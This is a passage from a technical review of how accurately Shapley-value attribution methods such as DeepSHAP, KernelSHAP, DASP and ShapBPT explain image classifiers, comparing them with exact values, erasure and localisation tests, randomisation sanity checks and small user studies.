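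On DNA, the backward-pass method that came closest to the Shapley values was DeepLIFT with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one. Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended this mixture because its scores were less noisy. Its accuracy is surprising because RevealCancel is usually more accurate than Rescale for a single unit. Evidently, a more accurate rule for each unit doesn't guarantee more accurate scores for the whole network.

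On MNIST, the backward-pass heatmaps looked noisier than those from sampling, and occlusion gave some areas too much credit and others too little. Occlusion measures a pixel's effect only when all the other pixels are visible. The Shapley value weights all 784 coalition sizes equally, so this case has 1/784 of the total weight.

Ancona and colleagues left out DeepSHAP because, with a fixed reference of zeros, they considered it equivalent to DeepLIFT with Rescale. Averaging over a background set has no effect when the set contains one image, and the software applies Rescale to each ReLU. The equivalence is less certain for LeNet-5's max-pooling layers because implementations handle them differently. The test did not measure how accurate DeepSHAP is with a background set of many images.

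### How DASP works

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, or DASP, uses the fact that a pixel's Shapley value is the average of its expected contributions at each coalition size. Stratified sampling estimates these expectations by drawing coalitions. DASP approximates them with a formula:

1. Choose a pixel i and a coalition size k.
2. For each unit in the first layer, calculate the mean and variance of its input when k of the other pixels, picked at random, are visible.
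3. Pass the means and variances through the rest of the network to get the expected score.
4. Add pixel i's own contribution to the first-layer means and repeat step 3. The difference between the two expected scores is the pixel's expected contribution at size k.
5. Repeat for other sizes and average the results.

A first-layer unit adds up the weighted values of the visible pixels. If the visible pixels are a random selection, this sum is approximately normal, with the following mean and variance:

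$$\text{mean}=k\mu,\qquad \text{variance}=k\sigma^2\Bigl(1-\frac{k-1}{N-1}\Bigr)$$

Here N is the number of pixels to choose from, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of their weighted values. The variance is zero when k = N, because only one coalition is possible.

In later linear layers, the weights multiply the means and the squared weights multiply the variances. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, and an exact formula gives the mean and variance of its output when the input is normal. If the input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for example, the average output is 0.4. Passing only the mean through the ReLU would give 0, as happens when DeepSHAP uses the mean image as its reference. For max pooling, DASP approximates the maximum of two normal variables by another normal variable.

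Using every size for a digit would mean 784², or about 615,000, combinations of a pixel and a size. Ancona and colleagues found that far fewer sizes are enough. Ten evenly spaced sizes give 7,840 combinations. Each takes two passes through the network, and each pass takes about twice as long as an ordinary one because it carries both means and variances. The total is equivalent to about 31,000 model runs, or 40 random orderings. A photograph with 50,176 pixels would take about 2 million runs. Chen and colleagues note that DASP needs far more computation than DeepSHAP, but could replace DeepLIFT's rules inside DeepSHAP's average over references.

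DASP is biased too. It treats the units in a layer as independent, although neighbouring units in a convolutional layer respond to many of the same pixels. It also assumes every activation is normally distributed, which is wrong after a ReLU. Even when it uses every coalition size, it is not guaranteed to reach the exact values.

### Why KernelSHAP did badly on digits

KernelSHAP was less accurate than plain sampling on MNIST, although Lundberg and Lee (2017) had found the opposite on decision trees. Ancona and colleagues suspect that KernelSHAP's linear model fits a complex network poorly. A worse linear fit makes estimates from a sample of coalitions noisier, but this error disappears when all coalitions are used, because the full regression gives exact Shapley values for any function.

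Black pixels may have made this worse. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so with a black reference they never affect the score. Permutation sampling gives such a pixel zero in every walk, but KernelSHAP may give it a nonzero value. Suppose we add to the min example a third pixel that the function ignores, and KernelSHAP happens to draw three coalitions: the first pixel alone, the second alone, and the first with the third. All three score 0. The best fit whose values add up to 3 is 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so the irrelevant pixel gets half the credit.

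The 2017 test ran KernelSHAP with a lasso penalty, which would push the values of irrelevant players towards zero, but Ancona and colleagues ran it without one. The 2017 test also used a less efficient version of sampling.

Tests on tabular data also show how much the result depends on the version of each method. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, counted the model runs that four estimators needed to reach the same accuracy on tables with 12, 60 and 96 features:

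| Estimator | Model runs |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired coalitions | 250 to 1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300 to 1,000 |
| Permutation sampling with reversed orderings | 200 to 500 |

Permutation sampling did better here too, but an improved regression method beat it in the 2026 benchmark, which had up to 101 players. So the result on digits is no reason to avoid regression when the players are a few dozen patches.

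### When sampling overtakes a biased method

A backward-pass method has a fixed error, while the error of permutation sampling keeps shrinking. Let b be the fast method's error for each player and σ² the variance of the player's marginal contribution. After m orderings, sampling has a mean squared error of σ²/m, averaged over the players. The two methods are equally accurate, on average, when

$$m=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i b_i^2}$$

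We can calculate this for ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + 100), a small unit on which Chen and colleagues tested DeepLIFT's rules in 2019. The table uses a reference of zero and the input (900, 100, −200, −300), which raises the output from 100 to 600. RevealCancel-Mean is Chen and colleagues' variant that splits the inputs at their mean contribution.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Root mean squared error | Orderings to match |
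|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 758 | 75 | −142 | −192 | 0 | |
| Rescale | 900 | 100 | −200 | −300 | 95 | 1.2 |
| RevealCancel | 720 | 80 | −120 | −180 | 23 | 20 |
| RevealCancel-Mean | 750 | 62.5 | −125 | −187.5 | 11 | 82 |

Two random orderings are more accurate than Rescale on average, but matching the best rule takes 82. Rescale is inaccurate because the unit is on for both the reference and the input, so its average slope is 1 and Rescale treats it as linear. In many of the coalitions between the reference and the input, however, negative inputs switch the unit off.

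In the example with f = min(i1, i2) and the references (0, 0) and (6, 6), DeepSHAP estimated (0, 0) instead of (0.5, −0.5), a total squared error of 0.5. If a sampler draws one of the two references for each ordering, the variances of the two pixels' credits are 2.25 and 5.25, which sum to 7.5. The formula then gives 7.5/0.5 = 15 orderings.

These examples have so few players that computing the exact values would be easier than sampling. For an image, we again assume that the score rises by 1 in total and that the players' variances add up to about 1. If the fast method's typical error is c times the average player's share, sampling needs about n/c² orderings, or n²/c² model runs, to match that error.

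| Typical error of the fast method | 196 patches | 784 pixels of a digit | 50,176 pixels of a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 times the average share | 430,000 runs | 6.8 million | 28 billion |
| equal to the average share | 38,000 runs | 610,000 | 2.5 billion |
| 3 times the average share | 4,300 runs | 68,000 | 280 million |

For comparison, a heatmap of all zeros has an error equal to the average share if every pixel deserves the same credit, and 4.5 times that if 5% of the pixels split all the credit equally. A method with an error of 3 times the average share could therefore be only slightly better than a heatmap of all zeros.

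Even so, sampling would need 280 million runs to match it on the single pixels of a photograph, which would take more than three days at a thousand runs a second. DeepSHAP with 1,000 references takes the equivalent of 3,000 runs. At this resolution, a biased method can be more accurate than sampling with any number of runs people use in practice. With 196 patches, sampling matches the fast method's accuracy after a few thousand runs if that accuracy is poor, and after several hundred thousand if it is good. The choice between the two therefore depends on DeepSHAP's error, which has to be measured.

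### Networks trained to predict Shapley values

Another way to avoid sampling for each new image is to train a second network that outputs all the image's Shapley values in a single pass. FastSHAP, by Jethani and colleagues, trains such a network without any precomputed Shapley values. Each training step draws an image and a coalition, adds up the predicted values of the visible players, and adjusts the network to bring this sum closer to the difference between the score with those players visible and the score of the fully masked image. This is KernelSHAP's regression, with one network trained on many images instead of a separate fit for each. On the three tables, FastSHAP's error was as low as that of the estimators compared above. Jethani and colleagues considered trusted values infeasible to compute for images and did not measure the error there.

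Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) measured this error in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. Their method, ViT Shapley, applies the same idea to a vision transformer with 196 patches. For 100 photographs from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they ran KernelSHAP until it met a convergence criterion. With paired coalitions, this took 300,000 to 1.2 million model runs per photograph, or 30 minutes to two hours.

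ViT Shapley's estimates had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with these values for the correct class and nearly 0.7 on average for the other classes. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 runs to reach the same accuracy, or 40,000 with pairing. After 0.8 days of training, ViT Shapley's network takes about 10 milliseconds per photograph. This saves a lot of time when there are thousands of images to explain, but a correlation of 0.8 leaves more than a third of the variation in the trusted values unexplained.

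Covert and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the average error of such a network:

$$E\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert\le\sqrt{2H_{n-1}\,(L-L^*)}$$

L is the network's training loss, L* is the loss that exact Shapley values would have, and H is the harmonic number, about 5.9 for 196 patches. L* is above zero whenever the patches interact, because no set of fixed credits can then match the score of every coalition. L* is normally unknown, so we cannot tell how large the error is from the training loss alone.

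*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) takes a simpler approach and trains a network on rough Shapley estimates. With million-sample KernelSHAP as the reference, the network's predictions had a much lower squared error than the 512-sample KernelSHAP estimates it was trained on. The errors in the training estimates are largely random, so the network can average them out over many examples. This would not work with DeepSHAP scores, because the network would learn their bias too.

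*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) builds the Shapley values into the classifier. It reports more accurate values than FastSHAP's on images, but it measures accuracy by including and excluding the highest-ranked pixels, not by comparing the values with exact or near-exact ones.

### Recent measurements of DeepSHAP

Direct measurements of DeepSHAP's error on modern image classifiers are hard to find, even in papers from 2025 and 2026. One difficulty is that DeepSHAP scores individual pixels, while exact Shapley values can feasibly be computed only when the image is divided into a small number of patches. Summing the pixel scores in each patch would mix DeepSHAP's own error with the error from summing, since even exact pixel values don't generally add up to the Shapley value of the patch.

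*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) compares DeepSHAP with exact Shapley values for a network that has only 12 binary inputs and interprets signals from an error-correcting code for quantum computers. Using 1,000 training samples as references, the study calculated both sets of values for 14,000 examples and compared the correlations between them. DeepSHAP seemed to give more credit to one type of error pattern, but the differences did not change the study's interpretation of the network. This result may not carry over to photograph classifiers, which have thousands of times as many inputs and usually many more layers in which errors can build up.

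Exact values are becoming available for larger problems. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculated exact Shapley values for an MNIST digit divided into an 8 by 8 grid of cells. These 64 players form more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, but the calculation took 34 seconds on one graphics processor.

Their algorithm starts with all coalitions as one family and calculates lower and upper bounds on their scores, using techniques developed for proving that a network behaves safely. These bounds give a range for every Shapley value. The algorithm then picks a player and splits the family into coalitions with and without that player. It keeps splitting until the ranges are narrow enough. If the two bounds for a family are equal, all its coalitions have the same score, and the algorithm doesn't need to evaluate them individually.

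On the digit, many families reached this point early. One likely reason is that the reference was black, so completely black cells made no difference to the score. After 25 seconds, the ranges were narrow enough to show the heatmap's main pattern.

The number of features alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is for this method. Within ten minutes, it found useful ranges for a network with 60 features, but not for three others with 28, 56 and 58. Boetius and colleagues used their exact values to test several sampling estimators on tabular networks, but did not test DeepSHAP. A small convolutional network with a few dozen coarse pixels would now be a practical test case for DeepSHAP.

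### How reliable the trusted values are

When the trusted values come from sampling, they contain errors too. If their errors are independent of the estimate's errors, the measured squared error is, on average, the estimate's true squared error plus the variance of the trusted value, so even a perfect estimate would appear to have some error.

For the MNIST test of Ancona and colleagues, we estimate that 7,700 orderings per digit give the trusted values a standard error of about a third of the average pixel's share, under the same assumptions about variance as before. This is accurate enough to detect large errors in a backward-pass method. If the 6 million runs were instead the total for all 50 digits, each digit had only about 150 orderings, and the standard error would be more than twice the average share. That would make differences between the more accurate methods hard to see.

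Covert and colleagues stopped KernelSHAP when the largest standard deviation was a tenth of the range of the values. Ian Covert and Su-In Lee had first suggested a hundredth, which would take about a hundred times as many runs, or 50 to 200 hours per photograph. Some of the disagreement between ViT Shapley and the KernelSHAP values may therefore come from error in the KernelSHAP values, so the true correlation could be somewhat higher than 0.8.

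On MNIST, averaging the error over all 784 pixels also understates the typical error on the pen strokes, because the average includes hundreds of black pixels with zero error. With a black reference, the correct value for these pixels is exactly zero, and DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, occlusion, permutation sampling and DASP all give that value.

Exact Shapley values apply to only one way of masking. In the min example with the input (5, 3), Rescale gives (0, 3) for the reference (0, 0), where the exact values are (1.5, 1.5). For the reference (4, 4), it gives (0, −1), which matches the exact values. Changing only the reference reduces the error from 1.5 per pixel to zero. The errors measured on digits with a black reference are therefore a poor guide to DeepSHAP's error on photographs with a background set of other photographs.

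## Tests that erase pixels or compare with annotated objects

Few studies have exact Shapley values for an image classifier, so most compare heatmaps in ways that don't need them. Some mask the pixels with the highest heatmap values and record how much the classifier's score falls. Others check whether those pixels lie on the object in the photograph. Still others replace the network's trained weights with random ones and check whether the heatmap changes.

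### Erasing and inserting pixels

An erasure test ranks the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest. For the deletion curve, the tester masks them in that order and records the score after each step. For the insertion curve, the tester starts from the fully masked image and reveals the pixels in the same order. If S(q) is the top fraction q of the pixels, the areas under the insertion and deletion curves are, as Rashid and colleagues define them,

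$$\mathrm{AUC}^+=\int_0^1 v(S(q))\,dq,\qquad \mathrm{AUC}^-=\int_0^1 v(N\setminus S(q))\,dq$$

With a good ranking, the score rises early as pixels are inserted and falls early as they are deleted, so a higher AUC⁺ and a lower AUC⁻ are better.

The insertion and deletion areas depend only on how the attributions rank the pixels. For min(i1, i2) at (5, 3), Rescale's attributions of (0, 3) get the same areas as the exact Shapley values of (1.5, 1.5), because the function's output is 0, 0, 3 on insertion and 3, 0, 0 on deletion whichever pixel comes first.

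Exact Shapley values don't always produce the best ranking either. Suppose the score rises by 10 if pixel A, pixel B or both are visible, and by another 4 if pixel C is visible. The Shapley values of A, B and C are then 5, 5 and 4.

| Order | Scores on insertion | AUC⁺ | Scores on deletion | AUC⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (by Shapley value) | 0, 10, 10, 14 | 9.0 | 14, 14, 4, 0 | 8.3 |
| A, C, B | 0, 10, 14, 14 | 10.3 | 14, 14, 10, 0 | 10.3 |

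The Shapley ranking is the best for deletion, but on insertion an estimate that wrongly gave B a value of 3 would beat it. B adds nothing once A is visible, so the best insertion order shows C right after A. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* makes the same general point and uses it to argue for searching directly for the best order.

Together, the two curves use the same masked images as permutation sampling does for one ordering of the pixels and its reverse. For a digit image with 784 pixels, these two orderings give 1,566 partly masked images, while the Shapley value averages over all 784! orderings. A heatmap can score well on both curves and still be far from the Shapley values.

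The tester also has to choose what replaces the erased pixels. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which attributes scores to shapes in the image, uses the same reference for the test as for the Shapley values. This is consistent, but any problem with the masking then affects both the heatmap and the test, for example if black patches push a network towards "crossword puzzle". If the test uses a different fill, a heatmap that correctly explains its own value function can score poorly because the test uses a different one.

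Comparing methods is even harder when their players differ. *MorphoSHAP* erases whole shapes when testing its own heatmaps, and pixels or regions when testing those of other methods. One step can remove a large part of the object for one method and a single pixel for another, so the areas depend on the choice of players as well as the quality of the ranking.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

Two early erasure tests used MNIST digits and compared two classes at once. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. To turn an 8 into a 3, they subtracted each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8", ranked the pixels by the difference and erased those at the top. They erased only pixels with a positive difference, and at most 157 of them (20% of the image). They then measured the change in the log-odds between the two classes, using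 1,000 images for each pair of classes.

RevealCancel raised the log-odds of the target class more than the other backpropagation methods did. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, did poorly. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that it needs those gradients to tell the classes apart. The subtraction makes the test hard for a method that highlights the whole digit for every class, because the differences are then near zero.

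However, the test suits DeepLIFT well, because the log-odds between two softmax classes equal the difference between their logits, and the subtracted DeepLIFT scores divide that difference among the pixels. The test also covers only changes made by removing ink, so it can turn an 8 into a 3 by erasing strokes on the left but can't turn a 3 into an 8.

Lundberg and Lee repeated the test with the same trained network, again masking 20% of the pixels to turn an 8 into a 3. They compared KernelSHAP, LIME, the original DeepLIFT and a newer version of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values more closely. KernelSHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples, and LIME treated every pixel as its own region. Lundberg and Lee concluded that estimates closer to Shapley values did better at changing the predicted class.

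This is weak evidence because the comparison covered only 20 images, compared with 1,000 in the earlier test. The methods also explained different outputs. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained normalised logits, while KernelSHAP and LIME explained the model's output, presumably the softmax probabilities. The test measured log-odds, so this difference, if it mattered, probably put KernelSHAP at a disadvantage.

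Nobody measured KernelSHAP's error, so it is also unclear how close its estimates were to the Shapley values. With 50,000 model runs, permutation sampling could complete about 64 orderings of a digit's pixels. Under the earlier assumptions about variance, its standard error would be about 3.5 times the average pixel's share. KernelSHAP's error may have been smaller or larger. The test shows that the estimates ranked the pixels usefully, which is possible even when most of the individual values are inaccurate.

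### DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP on colour images

Jethani and colleagues ran one of the few erasure tests that include DeepSHAP. They explained a ResNet-50's predictions on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, dividing every image into 14 by 14 tiles. For methods that score single pixels, they added up the scores in each tile.

The original classifier had never been trained on masked images, so they trained a separate evaluation network to predict its output from images with randomly masked tiles. They then measured how often this network's top class matched the original prediction as they removed tiles (exclusion) or added them (inclusion). The table gives the area under each resulting curve, where lower is better for exclusion and higher is better for inclusion.

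| Method | CIFAR-10, exclusion | CIFAR-10, inclusion | ImageNette, exclusion | ImageNette, inclusion | Minutes per 1,000 ImageNette images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 6 |
| KernelSHAP, reference of zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1,090 |
| KernelSHAP, surrogate network | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 586 |
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.3 |

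FastSHAP and the second version of KernelSHAP both use the surrogate network, which is the kind Frye and colleagues used. The times exclude the training these two methods require. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer and does not estimate Shapley values.

DeepSHAP did about as well as KernelSHAP with a reference of zeros, except on ImageNette inclusion, and took less than a hundredth of the time on ImageNette. However, KernelSHAP ran with its default settings, which took about 65 seconds per ImageNette photograph. Covert and colleagues later needed 30 minutes to two hours per photograph to get KernelSHAP to converge with the same number of patches. Their classifier and hardware were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the KernelSHAP values in this test were still noisy. The similar scores therefore don't show that DeepSHAP estimates Shapley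 values just as accurately, because two poor estimates can have similar erasure scores without being close to each other or to the exact values.

Changing the value function affected the scores much more than changing the estimator. Replacing the zeros with the surrogate improved KernelSHAP's CIFAR-10 scores by 0.10 and 0.08, while DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP with zeros differed by only 0.01. The evaluation network was trained in almost the same way as the surrogate, except for how often each number of masked tiles appeared. The test therefore favoured methods that used the surrogate, and it does not fairly estimate how DeepSHAP would have done under its own masking.

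The results also show why the area under one curve isn't enough to compare methods. KernelSHAP with the surrogate had the best inclusion scores on both collections, but FastSHAP and Grad-CAM beat it on exclusion. In the example with pixels A, B and C, no ranking was best on both curves even though the Shapley values were exact.

Areas under the curve from different papers are comparable only if the test is the same. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* reports exclusion scores of 0.76 and 0.78 for FastSHAP on two other image classifiers. These scores cover only the top 50% of the features, which leaves out the part of the curve where accuracy is lowest, so they can't be compared directly with FastSHAP's much better score on ImageNette.

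### Overlap with an annotated object

A localisation test compares the heatmap with an object mask, the set of pixels that a human annotator has marked as belonging to the object. The usual score is the intersection over union, or IoU. If S is the set of highest-ranked pixels and G is the mask,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(S,G)=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S\cup G|}$$

The IoU is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. It depends on how many pixels we select, so Rashid and colleagues calculate it for every fraction q. They report the highest value (max-IoU) and the area under the curve (AU-IoU).

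Neither number is easy to interpret without knowing the size of the object. Suppose it covers a fraction g of the image. Even for a perfect ranking, which puts every object pixel ahead of every background pixel, the IoU is q/g up to q = g and g/q after that. The area under this curve is

$$\text{AU-IoU}=\frac g2+g\ln\frac1g$$

This is 0.51 for an object that covers 30% of the image and 0.28 for one that covers 10%, and it never exceeds 0.61. The max-IoU has the opposite problem. Selecting the whole image always gives an IoU of g, so even a random ranking gets at least 0.3 if the object covers 30% of the image.

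The main difficulty is that the classifier may not use the whole object. Suppose a dog covers 30% of a photograph, but the classifier responds only to its nose, which covers 1%. Exact Shapley values give all the credit to the nose and zero to every other pixel. If we rank those pixels at random, the max-IoU is 0.3, the same as for a completely random heatmap. A heatmap that colours the entire dog evenly scores 1, although 29 of every 30 pixels it highlights have no effect on the classifier.

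Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a network may rely on part of an object or on something correlated with it. They argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, since every method faces the same conditions. That holds only if all methods are equally likely to trace the object by accident, and ShapBPT's colour-based regions are more likely to do so than rectangles.

The form of the annotation can also change the ranking of the methods. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* scored heatmaps for a ResNet-50 against both object masks and bounding boxes. O-Shap had a higher mean IoU than ordinary SHAP against masks (0.34 versus 0.28), but a lower one against boxes (0.47 versus 0.61). A box also contains background around the object, so a heatmap that follows the outline closely leaves part of the box empty. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the reversal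 is not evidence that either method's values were more accurate.

### ShapBPT's seven tasks

The largest recent comparison of Owen-value methods is the one that Rashid and colleagues ran for ShapBPT. It used both areas from the erasure test and both IoU scores on seven tasks:

| Data | Model to explain | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | ResNet-50 | 574 |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | ideal linear model | 574 |
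| ImageNet-S50 photographs | Swin vision transformer | 621 |
| ImageNet-S50 photographs | ViT-Base16 vision transformer | 593 |
| MS-COCO photographs | YOLO11s object detector | 274 |
| CelebA faces | convolutional network for facial features | 400 |
| MVTec hazelnuts | anomaly detector | 280 |

The count for CelebA is uncertain. The summary gives 400 images, but the appendix gives 106 in one place and 436 in another.

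The comparison tested ShapBPT (which uses a colour-based tree), SHAP's Partition explainer (which uses rectangles) and LIME with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 model runs. It also included several gradient methods, among them SHAP's Gradient Explainer. It did not include DeepSHAP, which is a different method from Gradient Explainer, so the results don't show how well DeepSHAP performs.

Averaged over the tasks, ShapBPT did better than the Partition explainer on all four scores, and 100 runs were enough for it to beat most of the other methods. Rashid and colleagues plot the scores without printing the values, so the size of ShapBPT's lead is hard to state. On ResNet-50, however, the Partition explainer had a slightly better insertion score, and Grad-CAM matched ShapBPT's overlap with the object masks. ShapBPT's advantage was clearest on the vision transformers, where the other methods gave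 much more credit to the background, and in outlining defects in hazelnuts.

Rashid and colleagues used an analysis of variance to test whether all the methods have the same average score, and rejected that hypothesis for every task and score. This means that at least one method differed from the others, but it doesn't show how large the differences were or whether ShapBPT beat the runner-up. Every method explained the same images, so comparing two methods image by image would have shown more directly whether one was better.

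The ideal linear model deserves the most attention, because its Shapley values are known. Its score is the fraction of the object mask that is visible:

$$v(S)=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|}$$

Every object pixel has a Shapley value of 1/|G| and every background pixel has a value of 0. The Owen values are the same for any tree, because the function is linear. A perfect heatmap therefore matches the mask exactly, and both kinds of test reward the correct answer. If the object covers 30% of the image, the four scores are as follows:

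| | Exact Shapley values | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AUC⁺ (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| AUC⁻ (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| AU-IoU (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| max-IoU (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.30 |

On this model, ShapBPT beat the Partition explainer at all three budgets. Rashid and colleagues then repeated the test with budgets from 100 to 2,000 runs in steps of 100. Average scores improved as the budget grew, but rectangles needed a much larger budget to match the scores that the colour-based tree reached at low budgets.

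A tree that follows colour boundaries probably does better because fewer of its regions contain both object and background. Both methods spread an unsplit region's value evenly, so errors occur only in these mixed regions. The result is good evidence that such a tree needs fewer runs when the classifier relies evenly on the whole of an object with clear edges. If the classifier used only the dog's nose, first cutting around the dog's outline would help much less, and the exact values would have no simple formula.

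### Randomising the network's layers

Erasure and localisation tests can both fail to detect a heatmap that doesn't depend on the class it is meant to explain. In a photograph with one object, a heatmap that highlights the object may score well whatever the network computes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heatmap with the original. They also randomised each layer separately. If the heatmap hardly changes, the method can't be explaining what the network has learned.

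In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) applied this test to methods that use modified backpropagation rules. They used 200 images for each of three networks: a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which measures how well two images match in their local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

DeepLIFT was the only modified-backpropagation method to pass. Several others, including guided backpropagation and common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, produced almost the same heatmap after the later layers were randomized. They also gave nearly identical heatmaps for different classes, such as "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph.

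Sixt and colleagues traced much of this to rules that pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and repeated multiplication pushes all starting scores towards the same direction. For example, if each layer's matrix replaces (a, b) with (2a + b, a + 2b), then after three layers a starting score of (1, 0) becomes (14, 13) and (0, 1) becomes (13, 14). If the two starting scores represent two classes, their heatmaps are now nearly the same apart from scale.

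DeepLIFT avoids this because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative contributions mix. A negative weight flips the sign of a contribution. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, the altered DeepLIFT converged to a single direction like the other methods. This is strong evidence that the mixing makes DeepLIFT sensitive to the later layers.

The most direct evidence on DeepSHAP comes from *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021). They randomised an Inception network layer by layer and found that both the DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP heatmaps changed. However, they left out the last step of both methods, which multiplies each pixel's multiplier by the pixel's difference from the reference. Without that step, the resulting values don't add up to the change in the score and are not estimates of Shapley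 values.

The omitted multiplication can strongly affect the result. For integrated gradients, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the structural similarity between the original and randomised heatmaps was almost twice as high with the multiplication as without it. This is because the difference from the reference contains the outlines of the image, which stay the same when the weights change. But the rank correlation between the heatmaps fell close to zero with or without the multiplication as soon as the last layer was random. The same heatmap could therefore pass or fail depending on the measure of similarity. Kokhlikyan and colleagues expect the multiplication to have the same effect in DeepLIFT.

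Exact Shapley values would have this problem too. With a black reference, credit can appear only on the pen strokes of an MNIST digit, so the digit stays recognisable in the heatmap however many layers are randomised. High structural similarity therefore doesn't show that an estimator is wrong.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises top-down randomization tests and compares them with an erasure test that replaces the 30 highest-scoring regions with patches from a blurred copy of the image. The two kinds of test can disagree because they detect different faults. Sixt and colleagues cite an erasure test that retrains the network on the erased images. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation scored equally badly on that test, below a random ranking, although only guided backpropagation ignores the later layers.

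Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that an estimate of Shapley values is accurate. The Rescale rule's scores for the ReLU version of min(i1, i2) change if we replace the network's weights with random ones, so the rule would pass despite its error of 1.5 per pixel.

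## Studies with people and the dispute over what Shapley values tell them

Heatmaps are meant for people to read, but erasure and randomisation tests involve no human participants. Few studies have tested Shapley values on people, and the best known used no images.

### Two puzzles on Mechanical Turk

In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. So they chose two models that anyone can understand and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to divide each model's output among its inputs.

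Thirty people divided a sickness score between two symptoms. The score is 5 for a fever alone or a cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. The patient has both, so there are 2 points to share. In either order, the first symptom adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each symptom has a Shapley value of 1.

Another 52 people read a story about three men who win a dollar for each question that the best of them gets right. The men get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they win $5. The third man never raises the best score. If the first man joins before the second, he adds 5 and the second adds nothing. In the opposite order, the second man adds 4 and the first adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (3, 2, 0). DeepLIFT's original rule for a maximum gives all the credit to the largest input, here (5, 0, 0).

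In Lundberg and Lee's study, the most common answer to each puzzle was much closer to the Shapley values than to LIME's answers or, in the second puzzle, to DeepLIFT's. So people seem to find it wrong for the best player to take everything, which supports Lundberg and Lee's case for a better max-pooling rule.

The puzzles are weaker evidence for the Shapley value itself, because participants could have reached the Shapley answers without thinking about orderings. In the first puzzle, the two symptoms are interchangeable, so any rule that shares out all the points and gives the two equal shares produces (1, 1). In the second, splitting the money in proportion to the scores gives $2.78, $2.22 and nothing, which rounds to (3, 2, 0).

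We can conclude even less about pixel maps from these results. The participants knew the model and produced the credits, whereas someone looking at a heatmap sees the credits and has to work out what the model does. Unlike photographs, the puzzles also had an obvious reference (no symptoms, no correct answers) and exact values. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, similarly argues that the whole field's guarantees hold in simple settings, where people have little need for an explanation, and are of little use for deep networks with many inputs.

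The sickness score also shows how easily readers can misinterpret exact values. The score would be 5 without the fever, but the fever's value of +1 could lead a reader to think that removing it would lower the score.

### Ranking four heatmaps

Rashid and colleagues did use photographs. They recruited 20 graduate students who had a background in machine learning but no detailed knowledge of explanation methods. Each student saw pictures of a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench, with four heatmaps of ResNet-50's prediction for each. The students ranked the maps by how much they helped in understanding the prediction. The methods' names were hidden and the order of the maps varied. This produced 80 rankings:

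| Heatmap | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT (colour-based tree) | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP's Partition explainer (rectangles) | 6% | 3.24 |

The two Shapley-based maps finished first and last. Both estimate Owen values for the same network with the same budget of 1,000 model runs, and they differ mainly in the tree that groups the pixels. The grouping mattered far more to these students than whether a map was based on Shapley values.

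ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles is statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.00008), but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) are not. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary. It used only four pictures, a very small sample, and having more students rank the same four would not make up for that.

The students' preference also doesn't show that ShapBPT's maps are accurate. They could not check what ResNet-50 had used, and they said they liked the maps because they were crisp and had little noise. A crisp outline can come from the tree rather than the network. The rectangles that the students ranked last had a slightly better insertion score.

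A stronger test would have people use the explanation, for example to predict how the network will classify a masked image or to spot the network's mistakes.

### An audit on tabular data

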